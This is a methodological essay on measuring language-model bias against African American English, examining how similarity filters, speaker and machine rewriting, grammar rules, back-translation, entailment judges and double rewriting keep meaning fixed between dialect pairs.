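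The effect of an encoder's blind spot depends on whether the audited model shares it. Suppose both treat habitual "be" as "is". The encoder will then wrongly accept "I am late to work" as a version of "I be late to work". This mistake won't create a false gap, because the audited model can't react to a difference in meaning that it doesn't detect.

The danger is greater when the audited model can distinguish meanings that the encoder can't. EmbeddingGemma has 308 million parameters, and the largest Gemma model in Yang's audit has 27 billion. If the larger model captures the meaning of habitual "be" and EmbeddingGemma doesn't, the larger model may rate the two versions differently because they mean different things, and the check won't detect that difference in meaning.

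The most worrying case is when the encoder and the rewriter make the same mistakes about meaning, because the check then misses the drift that the rewriter introduced. This could easily happen when one language model rewrites the texts and a related one checks them. It could also happen with human rewriters, since a crowd worker who has read mostly SAE may misinterpret the same AAE words as an encoder trained mostly on SAE.

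### A measured case from Korean

Nobody seems to have measured how much a shared blind spot inflates the results of a meaning check. The closest measurement comes from *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026), a study of five Korean regional dialects.

Han tested how well synthetic dialect text can replace real dialect text as training data. The synthetic text was made by using rules to insert regional words and endings into standard Korean sentences. Han trained one model on this text and another on real dialect, then calculated the first model's improvement as a percentage of the second's. One of the scores, region match, was based on the presence of words from a list of markers for the right region. On this score the result was 119.3%, so the synthetic data appeared to work better than the real data.

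The rules could produce every marker on the scoring list. When Han instead compared the models' output with human-written sentences, the synthetic data scored 72.4%.

To test whether the overlap was responsible, Han withheld 20% of the markers from the rules and scored new models only on those markers. The table gives the percentage of the improvement that synthetic training sets of the same size achieved.

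| Score | Rules had all the markers | Rules lacked the scored markers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of dialect vocabulary | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Understanding dialect | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to human-written dialect | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The two scores that relied on the list collapsed, while the three that didn't rely on it rose slightly. Han also left the trained models alone and changed only the scoring list. The result for dialect vocabulary went from −54.8% with no overlap to 84.8% with complete overlap. (A negative figure means that the model scored below one with no dialect training.)

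This is strong evidence that a score can look excellent because it relies on the same assumptions as the process that made the data. The evidence is imperfect, since the two training sets shared only about two-thirds of their source sentences and Han ran no human evaluation. A meaning check could be inflated in a similar way. If a rewriter and an encoder have both learned that "finna" means "finally", a high similarity score shows only that they make the same mistake. But the parallel is loose, because Han could count the markers on two lists, whereas no one can list what an encoder treats as equivalent. The size of the inflation in a dialect experiment therefore remains unknown.

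### Several encoders, several cut-offs

An experimenter can reduce the risk from shared origins by using encoders from different families. She can inspect any pair on which they disagree, but their agreement is only modest reassurance. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that two proxies can be enough to recover an effect exactly under certain conditions, including that the proxies are independent. Chen and colleagues showed that two proxies inferred from the same text violate this requirement. In their simulation, with a true effect of 1.3, the bias was 0.004 or 0.043 when the proxies came from separate texts and 0.130 or 0.107 when they came from the same one. Two encoders applied to the same pair of tweets also produce proxies from the same text, regardless of who built them.

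She can also report the gap at several cut-offs, but on their own these figures are easy to misread. The invented example shows this if we add a stricter filter that leaves 200 lightly dialectal, 20 heavily dialectal and 20 drifted pairs.

| Filter | Pairs | Mean gap | Drifted share | Heavily dialectal share of equivalent pairs | True effect in equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.30 | 10.0% | 50% | 0.20 |
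| Moderate | 655 | 0.27 | 10.7% | 31% | 0.16 |
| Strict | 240 | 0.21 | 8.3% | 9% | 0.12 |

The strict filter's estimate of 0.21 is close to the true effect of 0.20, but most of the drop in the mean gap comes from the loss of heavily dialectal pairs, and about one pair in twelve has still drifted. A researcher who saw only the mean gap would probably conclude, wrongly, that drift had caused a third of the original result and that the filter had removed it.

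### Dialect density before and after

The problem is visible in the column for heavily dialectal pairs, so experimenters should report dialect density before and after any filter. *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (2022) describes a common measure, the number of dialect tokens divided by the number of words.

Dorn and colleagues adapted an automatic measure to tweets. Their program scores 15 features, such as habitual "be", completive "done" and a missing "is", from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. The averages correlated at 0.68 with the percentage of African American residents in the writer's neighbourhood, so the measure has some validity. But the program misses some features and misidentifies others. It also counts the n-word and certain uses of "ass", so an experimenter worried about losing AAE grammar should report the grammatical features separately.

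She could also use density to improve the filter, by removing the lowest-scoring pairs within each band of similar density instead of applying one cut-off to all pairs. A tweet full of AAE would then be compared only with others like it. In the model above, this holds b·dᵢ roughly constant within each band, so the remaining differences in score come from meaning and noise. If a filter has already removed too many dense pairs, she can give the remaining dense pairs more weight. In the invented example, weighting the two equivalent groups equally again would restore an effect of 0.20 among them. Neither step removes drift that the encoder can't detect.

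### How much drift would explain the result?

The most useful thing to report may be the amount of drift that would be needed to produce the whole gap. If faithful pairs had no gap at all, the drifted pairs would have to account for everything, and

gap needed in drifted pairs = mean gap / share of drifted pairs

In the invented example this is 0.30/0.10, or 3.0. A log ratio of 3.0 means the adjective is about 20 times as probable after the AAE version as after the SAE one. A reader can decide whether misreadings could plausibly produce a difference that large.

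The same calculation applies to Hofmann's mock trials, where the conviction rate on the meaning-matched pairs was 8.5 percentage points higher for AAE. Native speakers rejected roughly 10% of a sample of 156 pairs. If such pairs explained the whole difference, their AAE versions would need a conviction rate 85 points above that of their SAE versions. Even if the true share of bad pairs were 16%, near the top of the margin of error, they would need a gap of 53 points in the same direction, which isn't credible. The death-sentence gap was only 3.0 points, so the rejected pairs would need a gap of 30 points to explain it, which is still large but less implausible.

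Yang's result for GPT-5.5 on reasoning problems, 91.1% correct in SAE against 88.0% in AAE, is far more fragile. If a slip that makes a problem unsolvable always turns a right answer into a wrong one, such slips in about 3.4% of the AAE problems would be enough to produce the entire gap. Yang found and corrected several questions in which the dataset's makers had accidentally replaced a word of the problem with the name of a programming function. Slips may not explain the gap that remains after these corrections, but ruling them out would require a very thorough check of the AAE problems.

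A researcher can also estimate the effect of a particular misreading using only SAE. She gives the model two sentences, "I am usually late to work" and "I am late to work", and compares its judgements. Because both are in SAE, any difference beyond noise comes from the lost habitual meaning or the extra word. If the log ratio is 0.41, as in the earlier example about reliability, and rewriters made this mistake in 5% of the pairs, the mistake would add about 0.02 to the mean gap. Lin and colleagues use a similar but more formal method. They delete information they know to be relevant, measure how much explanatory power their analysis loses, and ask whether a loss of that size could change the sign of the effect.

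These calculations work best when a few pairs are badly wrong, and are much less reassuring about a small difference in nearly all the pairs, such as the punctuation that Groenwold's workers had to add or the emoticons they had to remove. If that kind of difference affected every pair, raising the conviction rate by only 8.5 points would be enough to explain the result, and the speakers who judged the pairs equivalent would have had no reason to reject them.

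## What other ways are there to hold meaning fixed?

An encoder can only score pairs that someone has already written. An experimenter can also control meaning during the writing, by choosing who or what does the rewriting, and can check the results with a method other than cosine similarity.

It matters which version comes first. If she starts from AAE tweets and adds SAE versions, the AAE is exactly what its speakers wrote, and any mistakes are in the SAE text. If she starts from SAE, she can use material with correct answers, such as maths problems, which tweets don't provide. But she then needs someone to write the AAE versions, and even a native speaker may find it odd to put a textbook exercise into the dialect.

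### Rewriting by speakers

Deas and colleagues started from texts in AAE. Two linguistics students, a computer science student and a social work scientist rewrote them. For some of the texts, several people rewrote the same one, and their versions agreed at 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, based on how many characters must change to turn one version into another. Similar wording doesn't prove that they read the text correctly, but people who know the dialect are unlikely to misread "finna" in the same way.

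The drawback is that the collection has only 346 pairs. With one verdict per text, a conviction gap like the 8.5 points in Hofmann's meaning-matched trials would have a standard error of about 3.7 points if the verdicts within a pair were unrelated. The experiment would probably detect that gap, but the 3-point gap in death sentences would be indistinguishable from noise.

ReDial, the set of reasoning problems that Yang later used, starts from problems written in SAE. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in AAE, taken from seven existing tests of programming, maths, logic and planning. The rewriters had to make each problem sound natural while keeping every number, condition and technical detail. Those who rewrote the programming problems had a background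 in computer science.

The speakers then checked and edited one another's work for naturalness. People who did not speak AAE checked that the essential information was still there, and GPT-4o checked for anything they had missed. A person reviewed every problem that GPT-4o flagged, and the faulty ones went back to the speakers until all of them passed. Despite these checks, Yang still found problems in which a word had turned into the name of a programming function.

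The correct answers allow a further check. If any reader can get the stored answer from the AAE version, the information needed to solve the problem has almost certainly survived. The 240 planning problems require adding up and comparing durations, so lucky guesses should be rare. OpenAI's o1 solved 226 of them in SAE and 222 in AAE, so the rewriting can have broken at most about 18. GPT-4o, asked directly, solved 188 in SAE and only 75 in AAE, a loss of 113 that is too large for broken problems to explain.

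When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o solved 183 problems in SAE and 159 in AAE. That loss of 24 is close to the 18 problems that o1 failed in AAE, so the argument no longer shows much. However, o1 also failed 14 of the SAE versions, so most of those 18 problems were probably just hard.

Lin, Mao and colleagues also inserted AAE features and other artificial changes into the SAE problems, and these lowered accuracy less than the speakers' rewriting did. They take this to show that artificial dialect misses conversational habits that models struggle with. It could also mean that people change more than dialect when they rewrite freely, for instance by making a problem wordier or more casual. Checking that the answer is unchanged wouldn't detect this, because a wordier problem can have the same answer. The check isn't possible for the questions in Hofmann's study, such as whether a tweet's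 writer is lazy, because they have no correct answer.

### Grammar rules

VALUE, by Ziems and colleagues, has rules for 11 features of AAE. A parser first labels each word's part of speech and its relation to other words, and each rule applies only under certain conditions. For example, the rule for negative concord requires an indefinite object, so it turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera" but would leave "He doesn't have the camera" unchanged. Multi-VALUE, the successor that Yang used, covers 50 English dialects and 189 features.

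Rules make it easy to see what changed, and an experimenter can switch them on one at a time. They also take very little computing, so they can convert large datasets, one of which has 390,690 items. But a faulty rule introduces the same error wherever it applies. In one of Ziems's examples, "I had written it" becomes "I done wrote it", which is closer to "I have already written it" and could change the order of events in a story.

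The speakers who validated the rules judged only grammar, so they might not have caught this. Three of them, all from Atlanta, rated each of 2,556 converted sentences. Depending on the feature, a majority accepted between 91.4% and 97.9% of the conversions, and all three accepted between 57.9% and 85.3%.

The validation also left out VALUE's word list, which has a larger problem. Ziems and colleagues built the list from word embeddings trained on tweets, keeping word pairs whose cosine similarity was high enough and then removing bad matches by hand. Among the replacements for "probably", the published sample includes "prolly", which is right, and "def", which is short for "definitely". People use "probably" and "def" in the same places in a sentence, so their embeddings are similar. The program picks a replacement at random, so "It will probably rain" can become a firm prediction.

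The dialect isn't very natural either. Ziems and colleagues describe their output as having an extremely high concentration of AAE features. That concentration suits a stress test but may exaggerate how a model treats ordinary AAE.

### Machine rewriting

Language models can cheaply produce more fluent dialect than rules can. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used a model to rewrite SAE test questions in five dialects, guided by examples that native speakers had verified. Human raters gave the rewrites average scores of at least 6.02 out of 7 for faithfulness, fluency and formality. *EnDive* then dropped rewrites that were nearly identical to the original, to make the test more challenging. This is the opposite of a similarity filter, so the remaining pairs contain more dialect but probably also more drift in meaning.

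Fluent output can still differ from how people use the dialect. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write tweets and interviews in AAE and counted seven grammatical features. They compared the counts with those from real tweets and from 272 interviews with AAE speakers. The table gives the frequency of four of the features in tweets, per 10,000 sentences.

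| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Completive "done" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did, but habitual "be" a tenth as often. GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did, but in the interviews it used it less than half as often, and negative concord less than a twentieth as often. People often used habitual "be" with "he" and "she" in their tweets, but by Dunlap and McCoy's count none of the models ever did.

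The models in this study are small and old for late 2026, and they were writing freely. Rewriting an SAE sentence leaves less room for the stereotyped stories of poverty and gangs that Dunlap and McCoy found in the invented interviews, though Kim's thief, who "creep" through the alley in the AAE version, shows that some stereotyping can get into a rewrite. It's also unclear how much the feature frequencies would change if the models had to convey a fixed message. But an experimenter who uses a model to write her AAE should at least count its features, because otherwise she may be measuring a reaction to how often the model uses "ain't".

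Machine rewriting is much easier to check if the texts are built from reusable parts. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used GPT-5 nano to translate requests for medical, salary and legal advice into AAE. Their 14,440 prompts were built from only 546 separately translated parts, such as a symptom or a question about seeing a doctor, so one native speaker of AAE could review every part for meaning, naturalness and stereotyped additions. The reviewer corrected two. A program also compared all 14,440 pairs and found that every number was unchanged, including symptom durations and years of work experience.

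This design is efficient and other experimenters could copy it, but it relies on one person's judgement. Tonneau and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.10% to 1.33% for the correction rate, but they reviewed every part, so there is essentially no sampling error. The uncertainty is whether another speaker would have made the same corrections. One accepted translation turns "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" into "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". Since "done" usually presents something as finished, a reader might think the weight loss had stopped, which would matter to someone deciding whether to see a doctor. The reviewer may well be right that it reads naturally as a continuing problem, but a check on numbers can't settle this, and an error in a single symptom would appear in 24 prompts.

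### Translating there and back

Back-translation is meant to check a translation without relying on speakers. A model translates AAE into SAE and then translates the result back into AAE. If the final text matches the original, the SAE version presumably kept the meaning.

Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025), in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, did this for 5,000 tweets with GPT-4o mini. They measured how often a model assigned the same sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) to the AAE and SAE versions, a share they call Dialectic Group Invariance. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.79 across four models. They attribute the differences in sentiment to bias, which assumes that the two versions mean the same. But in one of their sample pairs, a crude insult in the AAE tweet becomes "don't be so difficult about things", and a fair reader could easily rate the two differently.

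*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives more attention to the problem of drift. It introduces REAL-AAE, a set of 17,479 triplets, each with an original AAE tweet, an SAE translation and a back-translation into AAE. Gemini 3 Flash produced both translations. The paper supports the triplets with two numbers that are easy to misread.

One check on meaning is a BERTScore of 0.95, which measures token-by-token similarity between the original tweet and its back-translation. Both texts are in AAE, and the calculation doesn't include the SAE version, but the paper cites the score as validation of the SAE translations when discussing its limitations. It reports no score for unrelated tweets, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.95 any two tweets would get.

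The other number is "91.3% semantic agreement" from three native speakers, who rated 2,000 of the triplets. They judged whether the SAE version conveys the same meaning as the tweet, which is the right question, and could answer "same meaning", "partly the same meaning" or "meaning changed". But 91.3% is the share of items on which all three raters gave the same answer, and the paper doesn't report the share they judged equivalent. The agreement could still have been 91.3% if the raters had unanimously answered "meaning changed" for half the items.

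The share of translations that the raters unanimously accepted is probably high, since the paper mentions that one answer dominated several of the questions, but we can only be certain that it is at most 91.3%. The reported agreement coefficient of 0.86 doesn't narrow this down, and it is slightly inconsistent with the 91.3% exact agreement, which implies a coefficient of at least 0.87 given three raters, three possible answers and no missing ratings. The raters were also members of the research team, although they didn't see any model outputs while rating.

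The same paper also checks the translations with an existing sentiment classifier. The classifier gave the tweet and its SAE version the same label in 81% of cases, but it labelled 4,440 SAE versions positive and only 3,392 of the tweets. Gemini may have made the tweets sound more positive, or the classifier may be biased against AAE, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. The paper treats such disagreement as a measure of translation quality here, but as a measure of bias when it audits other models.

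### Errors that reverse on the way back

As with Kim's prompts, translating back can undo an error made in the first translation. Gemini could turn "I be late to work" into "I am late to work" and back again, and the check would give a perfect score even though the SAE version has lost the habitual meaning. Using one model for both directions makes this more likely, because a model that treats "be" as the AAE word for "is" will make the same substitution each way.

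Translating back can undo a change in tone in the same way. In one REAL-AAE example, the writer repeats a swear word three times, and the SAE version has "nonsense" three times instead. If the model adds swearing when it writes AAE, translating back into AAE restores what the first translation removed.

Back-translation can also flag a correct translation as wrong. A perfect SAE version may come back in different words because AAE has many ways to say the same thing.

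### Conditioning on the model's own answers

The REAL-AAE paper tries to remove drift from its bias measure with a conditional version of Hassan's invariance. If y is the sentiment label that the audited model gives to each version, the measure is

cDGI = Pr( y(AAE) = y(SAE) | y(AAE) = y(back-translated AAE) )

It takes the tweets whose original and back-translation get the same label, and reports how often the SAE version gets that label too. It also leaves out tweets whose back-translation the native speakers found unnatural. The idea is that a stable label shows the translation did no harm, so any remaining disagreement is due to dialect.

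Conditioning raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.09 for each of the six models. The paper concludes that drift explains only a small part of the disagreement, because 82% to 95% of it remained. But translation errors that back-translation reverses pass this condition easily. The tweet and its back-translation are then nearly identical and get the same label, while the SAE version means something else. If the SAE version gets a different label, the measure counts the translation error as dialect bias.

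Conditioning on the model's own predictions also selects the tweets that the model finds easy. Suppose that a model has no dialect bias, that the translations are perfect, and that there are only two labels, of which the model independently picks the right one 80% of the time for each text. Two versions then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Among tweets where the original and the back-translation agree, the SAE version agrees with probability

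(0.8³ + 0.2³) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.52/0.68 = 0.76

Agreement rises by 0.08 even when there is no drift to remove, so the size of the rise does not measure drift. The condition can also remove real bias. If a back-translation has more dialect than the original and the model rates it lower for that reason, the tweet drops out of the calculation. Each model's predictions also select a different set of tweets, so two models' scores are not based on the same texts.

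The paper reports how often all three versions get the same label, which allows a more informative comparison. In the variant without the naturalness filter, dividing this rate by the conditional agreement gives the share of tweets for which the two AAE versions agree.

| Model | AAE and SAE agree | Original and back-translated AAE agree | cDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
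| Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The last two models look by far the most biased on cDGI, but most of their inconsistency probably has nothing to do with dialect, because they change their label about as often between two AAE versions as between AAE and SAE. For the other four, the label changes more often between the tweet and its SAE version than between the tweet and its back-translation, by 10 to 19 points. That is better evidence of a dialect effect, though translation errors that back-translation undoes could still account for some of the difference.

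### Entailment tests and model judges

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences have the same truth conditions if each entails the other, so a researcher can test a pair by running an entailment classifier in both directions. Testing only one direction can miss added or lost detail. For example, "She is late because of the bus" entails "She is late", but the reverse is not true. The classifier should find no entailment in either direction between "She is often late" and "She is late".

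An entailment classifier reads the two texts together, and its training data include contradictions that share most of their words with the original, so it is better suited than cosine similarity to detecting an added "not". But truth conditions are only part of meaning. If "nonsense" replaced a swear word, the classifier might still find that each text entails the other. That would be fine for a question about facts, but not for one about the speaker's character.

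The classifier also has to understand the dialect. In Ziems's tests, adding negative concord to sentences made RoBERTa misclassify about 7% of the items it had got right. If a classifier wrongly rejected 7% of faithful pairs in each direction, independently, requiring pairs to pass in both directions would reject about 13.5% of them. The rejected pairs would be those with the most AAE grammar, as with a similarity filter.

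A researcher can instead ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. How well this works depends heavily on the test. In *Guarding the Meaning*, a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, had a precision of over 90% on the high-similarity pairs of the STS Benchmark. On the harder paraphrases in Zinkovich's study, a language model alone scored 0.530. Neither test used dialect. *Guarding the Meaning* also used the same Qwen model to write the paraphrases it judged, so the same blind spots affected both the writing and the judging.

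The best direct evidence on whether models read AAE correctly comes from the errors that Deas and colleagues found in 2023. The models they tested seemed to understand "ain't", double negation and habitual "be", but had trouble with words and constructions that look like SAE and mean something else. In AAE, "It used to be broken controllers" means that there used to be broken controllers, but GPT-4 wrote that controllers used to break. When a writer had "been wilding since a juvi", meaning since childhood, ChatGPT dated the behaviour to "my time in juvenile detention", which would give the defendant a criminal record in a mock trial.

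Today's models are far better and might judge all of these correctly, but nobody seems to have published a current model's accuracy at telling faithful SAE versions of AAE from plausible misreadings. The unreported share of "same meaning" answers for REAL-AAE would help by showing how well a recent model translates AAE. Until such figures exist, ReDial's arrangement, in which the model flags suspicious pairs and people make the decisions, seems sensible.

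An experimenter could also ask the model narrow questions about each version separately, such as whether the writer is late today or often late. Asking a few AAE speakers the same questions would show whether to trust the model's answers.

### Rewriting twice

Even a faithful machine translation of a tweet into SAE differs from the original in ways unrelated to dialect. The model may fix typos, add full stops and smooth out the rhythm, so an experimenter who compares the two versions also measures the effect of these changes.

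In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how properties such as length affect the scores that reward models give a language model's answers during training. They found that rewriting an answer to change one property also changed others. So they rewrote the answer a second time to restore the original property, and compared the two rewrites instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original.

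For dialect, let x be the AAE tweet, S its SAE rewrite and A the rewrite of S back into AAE. Write f for the audited model's score, β for the effect of dialect, r for the effect of tidying in the first rewrite and r′ for the total effect of tidying after both. If these effects simply add up, then

f(x) − f(S) = β − r

f(A) − f(S) = β + r′ − r

Suppose that AAE raises a model's probability of convicting by 0.10, and that tidying lowers it by 0.15 after one rewrite and by a total of 0.14 after two. The ordinary comparison then gives an effect of 0.25, two and a half times the true one, while the comparison of rewrites gives 0.11.

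Some errors of meaning also cancel. If the model turns "finna" into "finally" and the second rewrite keeps "finally", both texts contain the same mistake, so it no longer affects the comparison. When back-translation is used as a check, by contrast, a surviving error is the kind one can catch. Neither method handles an error that reverses on the way back. If "I be late" becomes "I am late" and then "I be late" again, the two rewrites differ in meaning as well as dialect.

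The method also works only if tidying has about the same effect in both rewrites. That may not be true for dialect, because a model may add punctuation when it writes SAE and remove it when it writes AAE. The rewriting model also produces the AAE used in the comparison, with any habits Dunlap and McCoy would find in it, so the result describes how the audited model responds to machine-written AAE.

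REAL-AAE already contains S and A for 17,479 tweets, so anyone could easily run this comparison on it. If the gap between the two rewrites were much smaller than the gap between the original tweets and their SAE versions, the ordinary comparison would probably be measuring tidying or the model's weaker AAE.

### The methods side by side

An experimenter can combine these methods, since some produce pairs and others check them. One option is to have speakers review machine translations and then to compare the rewrites as well.

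| Method | What it controls | What it can miss | The AAE used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Mismatched topics and gross errors | Small changes of meaning | Any, but a cut-off favours light dialect | Very low |
| Speakers rewrite AAE in SAE | Meaning and tone, as fluent readers understand them | Slight softening of tone | As people wrote it | High |
| Speakers rewrite SAE problems in AAE | The information needed for the answer | Changes in register or length | Written by speakers, on textbook topics | High |
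| Grammar rules | Everything the rules don't touch | A faulty rule, repeated everywhere | Often too dense | Low once written |
| Machine rewriting with speaker review | Errors that the reviewers notice | Unusual use of features | Machine-written if the source is SAE | Low to moderate |
| Back-translation | Errors that survive the return trip | Errors that reverse | Any | Low |
| Entailment tests and model judges | Contradictions and changed facts | Tone, and dialect the model misreads | Any, but false rejections favour light dialect | Low |
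| Double rewriting | Tidying and errors shared by both rewrites | Errors that reverse | Machine-written | Low |
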